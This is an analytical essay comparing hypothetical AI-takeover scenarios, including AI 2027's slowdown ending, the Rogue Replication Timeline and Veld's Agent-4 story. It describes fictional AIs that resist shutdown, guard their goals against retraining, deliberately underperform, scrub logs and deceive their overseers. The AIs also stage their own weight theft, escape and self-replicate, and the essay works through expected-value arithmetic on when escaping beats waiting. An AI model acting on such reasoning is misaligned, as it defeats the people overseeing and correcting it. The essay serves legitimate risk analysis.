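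In the second ending the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the memory that the half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers then take saved versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but when the researchers press for details, the saved versions contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand and shape an AI's goals, and had hidden its methods so that it could use them on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and it doesn't resist.

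Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, is also misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can follow, so it can't plot without its overseers noticing. It makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. To make up for this, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He effectively closes the AI projects of five trailing companies and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share, so it can take more care and still pull ahead. By April 2028 it has Safer-4, an aligned AI far more capable than any human, and runs nearly half a million copies at 40 times human speed.

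DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't risk slowing down, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. By June the Chinese government trusts DeepCent-2, which is secretly misaligned. American diplomats offer a set of tests that would expose the misalignment. The Chinese run the tests in their own data centres and find no sign of misalignment, and the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests.

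In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits, in deniable terms, that it cares nothing for China and wants to accumulate power and compute and pursue research tasks forever. It asks what Safer-4 will offer. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so it agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few per cent of space.

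The bargain is possible partly because the two sides value different things. The Americans care a great deal about Earth and DeepCent-2 hardly at all, so DeepCent-2 loses little by giving it up. The bargain also depends on the threat of force. DeepCent-2 helps to run China, which has its own data centres, robot factories and nuclear weapons, and has been making vague threats of war. Safer-4's side makes concessions to avoid that war, and would have far less reason to make them to an AI that no state was sheltering.

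Consensus-1 appears again, this time to enforce the deal. The AIs write a decoy treaty for the public that gives both countries nearly everything they want, but Consensus-1's first duty is to uphold the secret terms. Both countries begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The US government therefore knowingly makes peace with a misaligned AI and lets it keep part of the universe. The Chinese government loses power around 2030 in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

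To most people the two endings would look alike for a long time, with a peace treaty, new chips in every data centre and growing prosperity. In the slowdown ending, though, one of the negotiators is loyal to humans and reports honestly. The White House can't easily check this itself, since AIs wrote most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

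### When waiting beats leaving

Both endings begin with Agent-4 deciding to stay where it is and build its successor with OpenBrain's compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why a misaligned AI might still try to escape. Agent-4 might find it too hard to make a successor share its goals, in which case staying would only mean waiting to be replaced by an AI with different goals. Getting caught after an escape might not hurt it much, because a company in a race could retrain the copies still in its data centres hastily and ineffectively. Escaped copies could also act quickly and aggressively, without asking humans for approval.

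How much the risk of discovery matters depends on what the AI can still do once it is under suspicion. Suppose that building a loyal successor is worth 100 to the AI, an early escape is worth 20 on average, and a shutdown is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the developer shuts the AI down before it builds the successor, staying is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 20 as long as *p* is below 80 per cent. These values are invented, but they show why an AI might accept a high risk of discovery if building a successor is worth much more to it than escaping.

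If the AI gets some warning and has a chance *q* of escaping at the last moment, on the same terms as before, staying is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* × *q*. When *q* is one half, the AI should stay unless *p* is above about 89 per cent. When a late escape is certain to work, staying is always at least as good as leaving early. An AI that expects to be caught therefore has reason to leave early mainly when it also expects the developer to block a late escape.

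Agent-4 has plenty of warning. The memo circulates in September, a newspaper prints the story in October, and the committee debates before it votes. Four of the ten members oppose the winning side in either ending, so Agent-4 could not be sure of the result. Waiting for the vote could still be sensible, since even a 50% chance of building Agent-5 is worth 50 on the numbers above. It is harder to explain why Agent-4 has no plan for losing the vote, given that it runs the company's cybersecurity.

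Two things partly explain why Agent-4 doesn't escape. First, preparing a hidden copy on an outside server would have been dangerous, because finding it would have turned weak evidence into proof. Second, the drive to survive belongs to the collective, which OpenBrain breaks up when it locks the shared memory. The half a million separate copies don't mind being switched off, so they may not resist much. But the second reason applies only after the lock. Before it, Agent-4 could have kept some copies inside the company and sent others out, as U3 did.

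Introducing Veld's 2026 sequel, which Kokotajlo helped to shape, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that Agent-4 might not accept shutdown quietly. The group called it plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight", and in the sequel it resists. This is a weakness in the slowdown ending, where humans keep control partly because a superhuman schemer accepts defeat, but the race ending doesn't depend on Agent-4 giving in. Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case staying would be a much better choice for it than escaping.

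### The authors' revised dates

AI 2027 is named for the year its authors thought the single most likely for AI to match humans across the board. Their median estimates, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of this happening, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*, first moving them later and then, in 2026, starting to bring them forward. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the project estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, up from the 65 per cent it had reported in February.

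The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, is larger. It starts from an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the schedule in the story. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the stage that Agent-4 represents, to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

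The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. It also relies heavily on one rough measurement of one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

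The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what Kokotajlo's team thinks should happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with him. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and spend the extra years on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but that date isn't a revised forecast.

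## The Rogue Replication Timeline, where weak AIs spread first

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (May 2025) departs from the AI 2027 story in mid-2026. In this version Agent-4 tries to escape, which it never does in the original, and by then more than a million weaker AIs are already running outside anyone's control. Ånestrand, who reviewed AI 2027 before its release, expects a more chaotic future than it describes, and he hoped to start a debate about rogue AI.

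### How the wave starts

In early 2026 in Ånestrand's scenario, a company develops the first AI that could copy itself from server to server without human help, but the first wave of replication comes about six months later, when somebody openly releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The delay fits Ånestrand's later remark that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. He concluded that rogue AIs would probably trail by a few months too, so the companies helping to hunt them would usually have better models than the rogues.

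Once the weights are public, people start the copies themselves, so nobody has to break into anything and the AI needs no hidden goals. Some people run the model with too few safeguards. Others deliberately send it out with instructions to replicate, and often with some cryptocurrency to pay for its first servers.

This makes the beginning more believable than those of the earlier stories. It requires a model that can earn enough to pay for its own hardware, a developer willing to publish it, and a few people reckless enough to let it loose. There is little doubt that such people exist. Ånestrand cites ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed to end humanity, apparently to see what would happen. His dates have proved less accurate. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AIs had broken into and out of computer systems but that full escape was still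 hypothetical.

### What the first hundred thousand want

By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue AIs are running in the story. Ånestrand sorts them by goal.

| Goal | Share | Copies | Who sets them going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People and companies that provide starting funds, usually for a cut of the income |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | States that want operations nobody can trace to them |
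| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | People with a cause or a message, or who tell the AI to do whatever it wants |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Malicious or curious people, plus AIs whose goals have drifted |

The moneymakers dominate partly because they start with more resources and spend so much of their income on more computing power. An AI that spends its earnings on spreading a message has less left for servers. The shares therefore reflect which AIs grow fastest more than what people in general would want from them. Many of the moneymakers still send profits to whoever launched them, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control what they do.

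The destructive group stays small because governments and AI companies go after it first, but it never disappears because other rogue AIs keep joining it. Some join after a user jailbreaks them, or tricks them into ignoring their rules. Others retrain themselves to remove their ethical limits and accidentally pick up harmful tendencies. These AIs hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks fail. They do the most damage in poorer countries. They also attack targets such as disaster relief, which are poorly defended because human criminals tend to leave them alone.

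None of them can train a far stronger successor within days, as Clippy did. Even the leading companies' models speed up research only a little at this point, and the rogue AIs have far less compute. They can still fine-tune themselves with a modest amount of extra training, or improve their scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Some gather alongside humans in online communities to work on improving themselves. Others try to free what Ånestrand calls their "imprisoned cousins" inside AI companies.

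A government would have trouble bargaining with this population. ALICE could telephone the president and speak for itself, but no copy here can make promises for the others, so a deal with one group would not bind the rest. The only trade is private. Someone, possibly an AI, opens a dark web marketplace called the Black Box, where customers can hire rogue AIs as freelancers.

Governments set up teams to find and shut down the copies. They can't remove all of them without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they start building systems to monitor how the world's compute is used. In the meantime, they deal with the most harmful AIs first. American AIs help US allies with this work, and Chinese AIs help China's partners.

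### Agent-2 gets out

In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, as it does in AI 2027, where Agent-2 then works quietly in a Chinese company's data centres. In Ånestrand's version the US government responds by stepping up its cyberattacks and letting Agent-2 carry out operations on its own. China also deploys more AIs, and the share of rogue AIs engaged in cyberwarfare rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

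Some copies of Agent-2 rent their own servers. A cloud provider notices several accounts paying large sums in cryptocurrency to run something very large, and realizes the customer may be a very capable AI. If the provider told the authorities, they would probably confiscate what it had found without paying for it. So the provider or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them on the dark web. Other people jailbreak copies of Agent-2 they meet online and persuade them to hand over the weights. Within a month, anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

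Any escaped AI that rents hardware could have the same problem. Its weights have to be on the machines that run it, and whoever administers those machines may be able to copy the weights, then sell, study or retrain the AI. The leak also depends on providers' incentives, which a government could change by paying them to report suspicious customers.

Rival companies also obtain Agent-2, and OpenBrain's lead shrinks to two months. OpenBrain now has little reason to keep the model to itself and releases it in April 2027. By then Agent-2 has replaced most of the weaker rogue AIs, which removes much of the defenders' advantage, although OpenBrain has newer, unreleased models.

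Many countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, but a few welcome them as extra workers. New rules require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities thoroughly. The companies object because rogue AIs are profitable customers. Agent-2 gets around the checks by hacking, stealing or inventing identities, and paying, persuading, tricking or threatening people to get their help. Most of the obstacles were designed for weaker models.

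Some of the help is voluntary. Several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people campaign for AIs to have legal rights, and polls show that 20 per cent of the public agrees. More people are frightened or angry, and some protests against AI draw over 50,000 people.

### The arithmetic of growth

The rogue population grows from about 100,000 in November 2026 to about 1 million in April 2027. If it grows at a steady rate, its doubling time *T* over those five months is

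*T* = 5 × log 2 / log 10 ≈ 1.5 months,

or about six and a half weeks. Each month the population grows by 58 per cent.

Growth was probably faster at the start. At the same rate, a population of 100,000 in November would have been 10,000 in June, around the time the first suitable model came out. So either people launched thousands of copies almost at once, or the early copies multiplied more quickly. Either would fit the scenario, because the people launching the copies provide money and governments have not yet organised a response.

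By mid-2027 there are 1.7 million rogue AIs. If mid-2027 means July, the doubling time has lengthened to nearly four months, and at the earlier pace there would have been 4 million. Ånestrand expects the population to approach what he calls saturation, where bottlenecks make further growth difficult.

Shutdowns remove existing copies, while identity checks make it harder to start new ones. Suppose that in an average month of the fast period the authorities shut down 20 of every 100 copies, an invented figure. For the population to reach 158, it must gain 78 new copies. If stricter checks cut that number in half, to 39, the total after a month is 119. Three months at that rate turn 1 million copies into about 1.7 million, which matches the story. To get the same result from shutdowns alone, the authorities would have to remove 59 of every 100 copies each month. The example shows why governments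 might put so much effort into identity checks that Agent-2 can often evade, since the checks can slow growth without catching everyone. To reverse growth, governments would have to shut copies down faster than new ones appear.

Hardware also limits the size of the rogue population. Replying to a reader, Ånestrand said he had at first expected rogue AIs to have larger effects, but that Agent-2 is too large a model for the population to exceed a few million. This limit is relevant to the dispute about whether ALICE could run on tens of millions of ordinary devices. A small model might, but a large one needs specialised chips, so switching to Agent-2 makes the rogue AIs more capable but lowers the number that can run.

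In AI 2027, OpenBrain's 250,000 copies of Agent-3 use a little over 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. If Agent-2 needed as much hardware per copy, 1.7 million copies would use about 8 per cent, and 4 million would use nearly a fifth. Enough chips exist to run several million copies, but rogue AIs would have to outbid or deceive the owners of a large share of them without attracting attention. The maximum number of copies depends on prices and policing as well as the size of the model, and it would rise as companies built more data centres or learned to run Agent-2 on less hardware.

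### Agent-4 breaks out

In August 2027 an engineered pandemic begins. A terrorist group has been using Agent-2 to develop a biological weapon to hold millions of people to ransom, but Ånestrand leaves open whether the group or careless research caused the pandemic. Many people lose remote work to cheaper AI systems, and hostility to AI is higher than ever.

In October Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain is about to replace it with a safer model. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027 it accepts defeat at this point, but in the Rogue Replication Timeline it carries out a carefully planned escape and copies itself rapidly across outside computers. OpenBrain finds out. Agent-4 then keeps a low profile, because an obvious attack might lead governments to shut down AI chips worldwide. Meanwhile it works on Agent-5, a successor it had probably begun designing inside the company.

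Agent-4 is better placed to escape than in the original story because a black market in compute already exists and some people are used to working for AIs. In the discussion of *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation*, one reader's summary is that Agent-4 takes over the world of rogue AIs. But the authorities have also had more than a year of practice, and by the summer they have hastily set up international monitoring of compute.

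The United States and China respond by building Consensus-1 together. In Ånestrand's version, Consensus-1 is an aligned superintelligence that answers to both governments, whereas in AI 2027 it carries out bargains that involve misaligned AIs. The two countries also introduce secure hardware that rogue AIs can't run on. By early 2028 Agent-5 faces an opponent with more resources, but a war could still destroy both sides, so Agent-5 negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space. The world settles into two politically balanced halves that expand into the solar system together, with superintelligent AI enforcing the treaty.

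Agent-5 gets something even though it is weaker, because defeating it would be destructive. Suppose the future is worth 100, a war would destroy 30 of that, and Agent-5 has a 20 per cent chance of winning. In a war, Agent-5 could then expect 14 and the governments 56. Any settlement that gives Agent-5 between 14 and 44 leaves both sides better off than a war.

The new hardware shifts these numbers against Agent-5. If its chance of winning falls to 5 per cent and a war would destroy only 10, the range runs from 4.5 to 14.5. Agent-5 therefore has reason to settle before the old chips are gone, while the governments have reason to wait unless they think it is improving faster than they are replacing chips. If people care mainly about Earth and Agent-5 cares mainly about having resources, people may also lose little by conceding space, just as DeepCent-2 could give up Earth at little loss.

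The settlement rests on two premises that are harder to accept. The first is that two rival governments can build an aligned superintelligence within a few months, during an emergency. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain alone needs until April 2028 to build one. If the joint project failed, the governments would have to negotiate with Agent-5 through an AI they couldn't trust, or without one. The second is that Agent-5 will accept an enforcer built by its opponents. It would want a way to inspect Consensus-1, or to keep enough power to punish a broken promise.

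### Whether small crises help

Ånestrand's most distinctive claim is that the early trouble makes this ending possible. A steady run of crises keeps politicians interested in international coordination, and Agent-4's escape then pushes the superpowers into cooperating earlier and more sincerely than they do in AI 2027. The crises also mean that when Agent-4 escapes, governments already have teams that hunt rogue AIs, laws against helping them and the beginnings of a system for monitoring compute, which the government in ALICE's story lacked.

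Some recent evidence supports the first step, in which incidents cause concern. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported in September that AI agents had got onto the internet without permission over the summer. Researchers were particularly alarmed that, in at least one case, the agents had coordinated with each other there. Their alarm is still far short of a joint programme between Washington and Beijing.

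Public opinion seems to move slowly in the story. By April 2027, with a million rogue AIs at large, 8 per cent of Americans consider AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5 per cent in AI 2027. OpenBrain's net approval is −32 per cent, compared with −28. These differences are small given the disruption, so most of the political change has to come later, from the pandemic and Agent-4's escape, which are both major crises.

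Early incidents can also make governments distrust each other. The United States and China launch many of the rogue AIs themselves, to use against each other, and one of these campaigns leads to the leak of Agent-2. For much of the story, each government has reason to suspect the other of a given attack. Agent-4 changes this because it threatens both governments and clearly belongs to neither. If it had offered to work for one side in return for protection, as US officials fear a rogue AI might in AI 2027, its escape could have made the rivalry worse.

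Preparation also loses value as the AIs improve. Identity checks designed for the models of 2026 don't stop Agent-2 in 2027. Ånestrand doubts that preparedness helps much against a superintelligence unless people have also solved alignment. The early crises could still plausibly provide time, working institutions and records of where the chips are before a superintelligence exists.

One reader of *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation* proposed tests to keep dangerous open models from being released. Another commenter thought these tests probably shouldn't go ahead, because visible rogue AIs would raise public concern about alignment. But in Ånestrand's story nobody controls the spread, which also gives terrorists a capable assistant and Agent-4 a ready-made underground economy. There are less harmful ways to show people the risk, such as publishing test results.

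### Human followers and release tests

One reader of the LessWrong version found the scenario plausible but thought it underestimated how well self-copying and persuasion would work together. The reader expected that if AIs of roughly human ability could evolve freely for a while, many would concentrate early on building a base of human followers, including cults. Ånestrand replied with his point about the size of Agent-2. He agreed that some rogue AIs might seek followers and that the idea deserved more attention, and he compared it to the AI rights movement.

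The limit on copies only partly answers the objection. A million AIs could each stay in touch with several people, and the rights movement already has a few million human activists. Human followers can also rent servers, pass identity checks and vote, which would ease the bottlenecks that limit the number of copies. The effect would depend on how persuasive the AIs were, and in the story Agent-2 is much weaker at politics than at hacking.

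A reader discussing Ånestrand's scenario first suggested the release tests, in which OpenBrain would have Agent-2 check whether any model about to become public was misaligned or could be adapted by terrorists. If a model failed, OpenBrain would lobby for laws against open models. If it passed, the reader considered it harmless. But most of Ånestrand's rogue AIs would pass, because they are following somebody's instructions to earn money and make copies of themselves. Agent-2 also appears about six months too late to examine the model that starts the first wave.

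A later version of the proposal, in the comments on *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation*, deals with the first problem. American companies would have to test a model before publishing it, and would risk losing their compute unless the model was too weak to proliferate or to help terrorists. The rule would still not bind developers in other countries, and one sufficiently capable release is enough to start the wave. A delay could still be worthwhile, since it would give governments time to build the monitoring that they rush to set up in the story.

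Stopping rogue AIs would not necessarily stop misuse. In the discussion of his forecasts, Ånestrand wrote that terrorists might find it easier to adapt a widely available model than to recruit a rogue one. He hoped that even the most reckless companies would hesitate to release a model as capable as Agent-3.

### If the copies never stop spreading

*A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation* begins much like Ånestrand's scenario but does not lead to a settlement. Its author expects AI progress to slow somewhat, so that fully human-level AI arrives only in the 2030s. During the delay, hardware, know-how and nearly human-level systems spread widely. By the middle or end of the 2030s, so many people run advanced AI that, as with Bitcoin, no one can recall it.

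Treaties and bans then stop working. The essay contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which spread slowly because they were hard to build. Societies give up on preventing attacks and focus on surviving them, as a patchwork of human and AI communities with plenty of redundancy. The author considers extinction the most likely outcome and offers the patchwork as an example of what survival might look like.

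The author said the disagreement with Ånestrand was over whether the major powers ever unite behind an aligned superintelligence that dominates the rest. The answer depends largely on hardware. In Ånestrand's story the crisis comes in 2027, when a few companies and countries hold most of the world's AI chips and can replace them. If it came ten years later, after powerful chips had spread everywhere, replacing them might be impossible. A slower takeoff gives people more time to prepare, but it also allows the technology to spread beyond their reach.

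Another commenter doubted that any division of the solar system would last, because some AI or person would eventually find a way to destroy everyone else and claim the space beyond it. The commenter was responding to the essay, but the same worry applies to Agent-5's territory in space. Ånestrand relies on Consensus-1 to prevent such an attack, so the peace lasts only as long as Consensus-1 can see what Agent-5 is building.

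### Hammond's "AI and Leviathan"

Samuel Hammond's "AI and Leviathan" described an earlier scenario with leaked, fairly weak AIs. Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption* introduces him as a senior economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that tries to connect Silicon Valley and Washington. He writes mainly about how institutions change, and treats rogue AIs as one of several pressures on them.

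In Hammond's scenario, several AIs with a limited ability to act on their own leak onto the internet and infect computers. Security experts are reminded of the Morris worm, which spread through the early internet in 1988. The AIs come nowhere near destroying the world, but the attacks and the growing value of AI set off a rush to bring computing and telecommunications under national control. The internet begins to split up. Open websites restrict access to keep bots out, and people move their conversations to private channels that can confirm users are human without revealing their identity.

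Some countries adapt by becoming police states on the Chinese model or monarchies like those of the Gulf. Others stay open by using AI to run their governments, in a more advanced version of Estonia's digital state. Others collapse, and strong states then use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. Hammond also discussed how AI might weaken states, and a timeline for what he called a techno-feudalist future, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*.

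In the scenario, AI reaches human level around 2029, but shortages of data and compute delay superintelligence well beyond that. Leaked AIs therefore have little chance to improve themselves, and societies have years to adjust. They do adjust, but each acts mostly in its own interest. When superintelligence seems to arrive, the engineers who build it are not especially careful.

Hammond's and Ånestrand's scenarios begin with a similar shock but reach opposite political results. In Hammond's, states close their networks and strengthen themselves, which protects them from weak AIs but gives them no joint way to handle a strong one. In Ånestrand's, the superpowers create a joint way to do so because Agent-4 appears while the earlier crises are still recent and threatens both of them at once.

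## An AI facing shutdown spreads itself among governments

Agent-4 stays hidden after it escapes in Ånestrand's story, but in Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* it writes to the leaders of several dozen countries and offers to work for them. Veld (2026) wrote the story as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project helped him plot it and consider the events at least plausible.

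### Three companies a month apart

In AI 2027, no American company comes close to OpenBrain. Veld gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind. This is probably an improvement. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms had called it "very wrong" to picture one leader with every competitor at least three months behind. He expected the companies to stay close because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results.

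With rivals this close, no company in the story dares to slow down. Each also rushes its models to market to raise money, so the public gets access to powerful AI earlier than in AI 2027. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses its medicines. Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the code faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model had identified the danger but did not report it. Protests break out, and Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for testing.

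NeuroMorph then raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while Elaris devotes 7 per cent and OpenBrain 3. Elaris also waits longer than the others before letting its model reason in a form that humans can't read, and it builds an aligned AI, Elara-3. Having more developers raises the chance that one of them builds an aligned AI, but also the chance that one builds something like Agent-4. Veld says he had Elaris succeed partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project.

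### A way out through someone else's theft

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team circulates its memo about Agent-4, much as in AI 2027, but this time Agent-4 has contingency plans. It would copy out its own weights only as a last resort. It prefers to let China steal them, which would also bring compute, a possible ally and someone to blame if the theft were discovered. Chinese hackers often try to steal from OpenBrain, and Agent-4 does much of the company's security work. It lets their next attempt succeed and covers the tracks so well that even the hackers don't know they had help.

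A reader had proposed this move in an online discussion of AI 2027, after asking why Agent-4 let OpenBrain lock its shared memory without resisting. The reader also suggested Agent-4 could plant a hidden way back into the network or influence the people deciding its future. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this the best objection they had received. They thought a staged theft might be riskier for Agent-4 than office politics. None of these moves had come up in their exercises.

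The plan works only if someone tries to steal the weights at the right time. Harms doubted that China would risk its spies to steal weights as early as February 2027, when it takes Agent-2 in AI 2027. He thought China would rather steal ideas for better algorithms and stay slightly behind. If he is right, Agent-4 could make its weights easy to steal and still nobody would take them. In Veld's story, China has already stolen Agent-2, which makes another attempt easier to believe.

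The stolen copy arrives at DeepCent, where a model called Deep-1, built from Agent-2, already runs most of the research. The staff tell Deep-1 to study Agent-4 and to beware of American tricks. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It starts a few copies of Agent-4 where DeepCent's monitors can't see them, learns about Agent-4's predicament and decides to cooperate. Veld compares their alliance to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs working throughout DeepCent. Each would like to drop the other and seize power alone, but neither is strong enough yet.

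One reader asked why Deep-1 would give so much compute so quickly to a smarter AI that had already fooled its developer. In the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, Veld replied that Deep-1 is desperate, because American companies have more compute and will otherwise leave it behind. Deep-1 also has some protection, since DeepCent's staff trust it more than an American model and would probably switch Agent-4 off if Deep-1 asked.

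Veld added that Agent-4 could insist on full cooperation at once because it could always copy itself somewhere else. But Agent-4 arranged the theft because going elsewhere would leave it with very little, so Deep-1 could reasonably have offered less and waited. Veld concedes that he isn't sure which AI has the stronger bargaining position, and that a slower, more cautious merger would have been more rational for Deep-1.

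### Two countries switch it off

The *New York Times* publishes the memo in October. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both and gives each the other's memories and logs. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise.

Elara-3 grows confident that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, but Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs and points out everything that looks suspicious about Elara-3. The human experts find the results ambiguous. They agree, however, that if a model this capable were adversarially misaligned, it could probably protect its goals from any further training, so the only remedy would be to shut it down and train a new model by other methods. The White House decides against running an AI that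 is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and has OpenBrain terminate every copy of Agent-4. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

In China, Deep-1 encourages the experts to doubt the American tests, and most of the experts lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two. But they still worry about sabotage, and Deep-1, which DeepCent renames Deep-2, has learned so much from Agent-4 that it is nearly as capable. DeepCent therefore freezes Agent-4 but keeps the weights in case the company changes its mind. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

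Agent-4 has now lost both of its large hosts, so it risks much less by revealing itself. In November the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, which uses more than 300,000 automated researchers to improve Elara-3. Agent-4 can't catch up with the compute of a few mining farms. It could try to take over the world or bargain for a share of the world's resources, and it decides that powerful hosts would help with either.

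### The offer to hosts

Agent-4 reasons that the United States and China could shut it down because they had other AIs to use. Most governments have nothing comparable and fear that the Americans will leave them behind. On 5 November, Agent-4 publishes its weights on so many public sites and underground forums that the US authorities can't remove them all. Then it writes to political leaders.

Agent-4 tells the governments that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It says they are right not to trust it completely, but should trust Washington even less. It warns that within a year the Americans will have a superintelligence and can turn every other country into a client state. It claims that with its help, a government could keep up for a while, press the United States to stop and solve some problems at home. It also says the government could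 watch everything it did and unplug it at any time. To leaders who might be tempted, it adds that it can also serve their personal ambitions. It includes installation instructions with the message.

The US government threatens any country that hosts Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and broad trade restrictions. It also makes a counter-offer, setting aside 15 per cent of US AI compute for governments that cooperate. They can use the best version of Elara-3 and adapt it to their needs. In return, they let American auditors inspect their large data centres for Agent-4. The United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

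| | Hosting Agent-4 | Taking the American offer |
|---|---|---|
| What a country gets | Free weights to run on its own chips | Compute and access to Elara-3 |
| What it has to accept | Sanctions and the risk of betrayal | Regular inspections |
| What it can't rely on | Agent-4's honesty | Access to later, stronger models |

The closest US allies are also offered seats on the committee that oversees American AI, with limited votes on the most serious decisions, including any that could give the United States a decisive military advantage. Veld lists these allies as Japan, South Korea, Germany, France, Israel and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. All of them accept and join the sanctions, and a number of other countries take the compute. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4 for minor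 tasks.

Agent-4 then creates demand for its own services by secretly helping criminal and terrorist groups. Some governments bring it into their police work to deal with the crime. When someone traces a crime to Agent-4, it claims that a user tricked it into ignoring its rules. Together with Deep-2, it runs tens of thousands of fake accounts that spread hostility to the United States. As war begins to look likely, many hosts let Agent-4 choose targets for their drones and missiles. It hacks the military software of those that don't, but neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 can break into any country's nuclear command systems.

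At the end of November the two AIs estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. They expect to lose their advantage as Elara-3 improves, so they push for a crisis while they are still strong enough to negotiate, which they do in December.

### Can a host retrain it?

Publishing its weights would normally be reckless for an AI, because anyone who downloaded them could retrain it. Veld's Agent-4 accepts this risk because it has perfected what he calls goal guarding, which keeps its goals intact when people try to train them away. If a host asks for something that would harm those goals, Agent-4 can refuse or deliberately do the job badly.

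The strategy fails unless Agent-4 can resist retraining. Otherwise, any competent host could turn it into an obedient tool, and Agent-4 would have armed dozens of governments without gaining anything. The American experts reached a similar view of its abilities, but they judged only what such a model could probably do. It is a much stronger assumption that Agent-4 could perfectly resist every kind of training by researchers who have its full weights and unlimited attempts.

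A host might also get useful work from Agent-4 without changing Agent-4's goals. If the host asked for software or a new material, it could test the result instead of trusting Agent-4's word. One reader suggested that Deep-1 might have done this, using Agent-4's known skills to improve itself without a merger. Veld answered that Agent-4 would realise what was happening and underperform, and that reading its knowledge directly from the weights would be slow. He was "pretty uncertain" about both points.

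Hosts could also question isolated copies of Agent-4 separately, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. Agent-4 might prepare consistent lies in advance, but every host could repeat the test as often as it liked. Interpreting the answers would require skilled researchers, and the governments most likely to want Agent-4 may have few of them because they have no strong AI of their own.

### How many chips the hosts would need

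A host needs its own chips to run the free weights. If compute is divided as in AI 2027, with 70 per cent in American hands and 10 per cent in China's, Washington is offering 10.5 per cent of the world total, which is more than half of what all countries other than the United States and China own together.

The hosts can't come close to matching this, but they may not need to. AI 2027's figures for Agent-3 imply that hosts with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute could run about 200,000 copies. Agent-4 may need more hardware per copy, but even a quarter of that number could advise ministries, fight crime and break into computer systems.

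Training a successor to compete with Elara-3 is harder, and Veld's hosts know that the Americans will eventually overtake them. In effect, Agent-4 offers them time, so hosting it makes sense if they can use that time to force the United States to stop. It makes less sense for a country with few chips, which gains almost nothing from free weights but a lot from American compute. The refusals would therefore probably come mainly from countries with their own data centres or bad relations with Washington.

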